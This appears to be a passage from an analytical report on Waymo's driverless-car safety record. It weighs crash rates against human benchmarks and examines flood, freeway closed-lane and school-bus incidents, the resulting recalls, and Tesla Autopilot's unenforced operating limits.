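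All five errors were in the direction of driving on rather than stopping. This may partly reflect how such errors are discovered, since an unnecessary stop holds up traffic but is less likely to lead to a recall.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table covers crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault.

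| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the benchmark of 58. Among injury crashes of all kinds, the largest reduction in number was at intersections, where Waymo had 15 compared with an expected 404. The percentage reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. Those 88 include any in which a human driver hit a Waymo from behind.

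Peer-reviewed papers by the company's researchers reported similar results over fewer miles. One covered 56 million miles and found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025).

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas. It covers the types of road that Waymo uses, except freeways. Waymo then adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each. The city average is 4, but if Waymo drives three-quarters of its miles downtown, the adjusted benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2, or 5.

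Waymo also raises the human benchmark for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of these crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries do not include this correction.

### Whether the limits explain the record

The matched benchmark makes it unlikely that Waymo looks safe merely because it chose easy streets, since human drivers would also have few crashes there. Human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are close.

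Weather is harder to rule out. Waymo describes matching its human benchmark by place and type of road, but not by weather, so the human figures presumably include crashes in storms that kept Waymo's cars off the road. If such storms accounted for 2% of human driving and 10% of injury crashes, leaving them out would lower the benchmark from 3.77 to 3.46 and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 81%. The weather limits could explain the whole reduction only if roughly four in five human injury crashes happened in the small share of driving that Waymo avoids.

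There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average human drivers on these streets, but it doesn't show that the limits made them safer. A direct test would compare the same software inside and outside its domain, which would mean sending driverless cars into conditions their designers don't think they should drive in.

The record also does not show how the cars would perform elsewhere. Lin, Guo and colleagues argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) that such studies cannot support general conclusions beyond the conditions they matched. They also note that the company with the best data has an interest in the result. They do not think this invalidates its analysis, but they call for open methods and, where possible, independent replication.

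Waymo replies that it takes its crashes from reports it must file with NHTSA, and publishes the report numbers so that others can repeat the analysis. It accepts that no comparison is perfect, but argues that human drivers probably leave more crashes unreported than it does, which would understate its advantage. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

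Expansion into new cities partly tests what happens when the limits change. Injury rates in Austin and Atlanta are about as low as in the older markets, so the ability to avoid ordinary crashes seems to have carried over. There is less evidence on the worst crashes. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but average human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance, and a fleet with that average rate would have about a 15% chance of having none.

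The crash rates in the table also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody, such as entering a closed lane or passing a school bus. Recalls, police reports and cameras on buses revealed these failures.

### Floodwater in San Antonio and Atlanta

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio approached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The water swept it into Salado Creek, AccuWeather reports. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that the weather service had two flash flood warnings in effect in the San Antonio area that day, though they may not have covered that road at that moment.

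Waymo tightened its limits the same day. According to the recall report, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The change reached all 3,791 affected vehicles at once because Waymo owns them. The company was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

A month later, on 20 May, a sudden downpour flooded streets in Atlanta, and another empty Waymo got stuck. The water arrived before the weather service issued a flood alert and before Waymo's triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

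A different Waymo carrying a journalist got stuck three times in the same storm, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). It drove into one flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were getting through more easily. Twice, a Waymo agent had to reverse it out remotely.

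During the San Antonio storm, Waymo's limits still allowed a car onto a road that flooded. The limits were tighter in the Atlanta storm, but they depended on a warning that came too late. A weather trigger can't detect a flood from a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how its cars would respond to such a flood.

Waymo then suspended service in six southern cities, which kept its cars out of floodwater there but also stopped trips on dry streets. In San Francisco on 18 November, the company had tracked a storm in advance and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). But it paused service too late to keep several cars from blocking traffic on flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

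These cases suggest that a weather limit reduces how often cars encounter floodwater but cannot replace a rule that makes them stop for it. The San Antonio car already had the information needed to apply such a rule. The journalist's car may not have had it, since it drove into at least one flooded road without slowing.

### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. At the launch, software director Pierre Kreitmann said that crashes are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can also differ from those on city streets (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

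On two days in April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. According to its recall report, it began to resume freeway trips on 25 June, after a software update meant to help the cars recognize construction zones better and give them higher priority.

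The incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (The Straits Times).

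California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". The department said the latest construction zone incidents had followed an earlier restriction and attempts to fix the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its fixes work.

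Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways in all its US markets, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. Its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways, and at the end of the month it still had no permanent one. Tests with human specialists at the wheel could continue.

This restriction is easier to enforce than a flood limit because freeways have fixed, mapped locations. It prevents all driverless trips into closed freeway lanes, but it does not make the software better at recognising a closed lane. It also makes journeys longer or slower for some passengers.

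The freeway incidents support keeping a new setting off limits until there is evidence from that setting. Waymo had driven well over 100 million driverless miles before it offered freeway rides, but its published comparison with human drivers covers surface streets, where the cars meet different kinds of closures at lower speeds. The June update may have reduced the rate of errors without eliminating them, but checking this requires the number of freeway miles driven before and after the update as well as the error counts.

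### School buses inside the domain

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. This happened on ordinary city streets within the cars' operating domain.

The cause was an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo's cars had long followed a rule to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. An update released in August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After the update, according to the recall report, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off. The company had created a shift within its own system, because the old rule was now receiving different predictions even though the streets and buses had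 not changed.

Waymo installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. But the Austin school district had counted 23 violations by late January, some of which occurred after the correction (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

One incident took place on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather on a dry road. The car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Referring a case to a human is the usual safeguard when a classifier is unsure, but here the human made the error. The NTSB found that five human drivers at the scene also passed the bus.

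In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was fully in place. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, although schools were on holiday for part of that period.

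School buses stop on ordinary streets in all weather, so limiting robotaxis by weather or type of road would not have prevented these violations without closing much of the city to them. Limiting their hours could have prevented most of the violations, but would have suspended the service for part of every school day. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses, and that the district says the company refused.

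Withdrawing robotaxis would lead to more injury crashes if people made the same trips with human drivers. At the rates in the crash table, moving a million miles in Austin from Waymo to average human drivers would add about 2.7. According to School Bus Fleet, human drivers also commit the vast majority of the thousands of school-bus violations that Austin records, but they far outnumber robotaxis, so this does not show which is more likely to pass a given bus. The district argues for a limit because of a particular danger to children, which the overall injury-crash rate does not measure.

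Waymo filed another recall in November 2026 for a different failure on city streets. One of its cars was following a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo fixed the problem with a software update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Limits that Tesla stated but did not enforce

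Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla told owners that Autopilot's steering function was for highways without cross traffic, yet for years they could switch it on elsewhere.

In March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention. It also listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for as a contributing factor. A software limit could have kept Autopilot off on that road without relying on the driver to know and obey a written one.

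NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part, and concluded that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how freely they could use the system. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls. After closing the investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether these changes were sufficient, partly because cars with the update had continued to crash.

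Waymo's software and staff have to notice when a car has left the conditions it was designed for, and in Atlanta they failed to. Tesla's written limits left that task to drivers, even though Autopilot itself gave them less reason to pay attention. Comparing the two systems does not isolate the effect of enforcing limits, because only Autopilot relies on a human driver.

NHTSA has since opened another investigation of Tesla's self-driving technology after 58 incident reports, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The agency also began investigating Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi one day after the vehicle launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).
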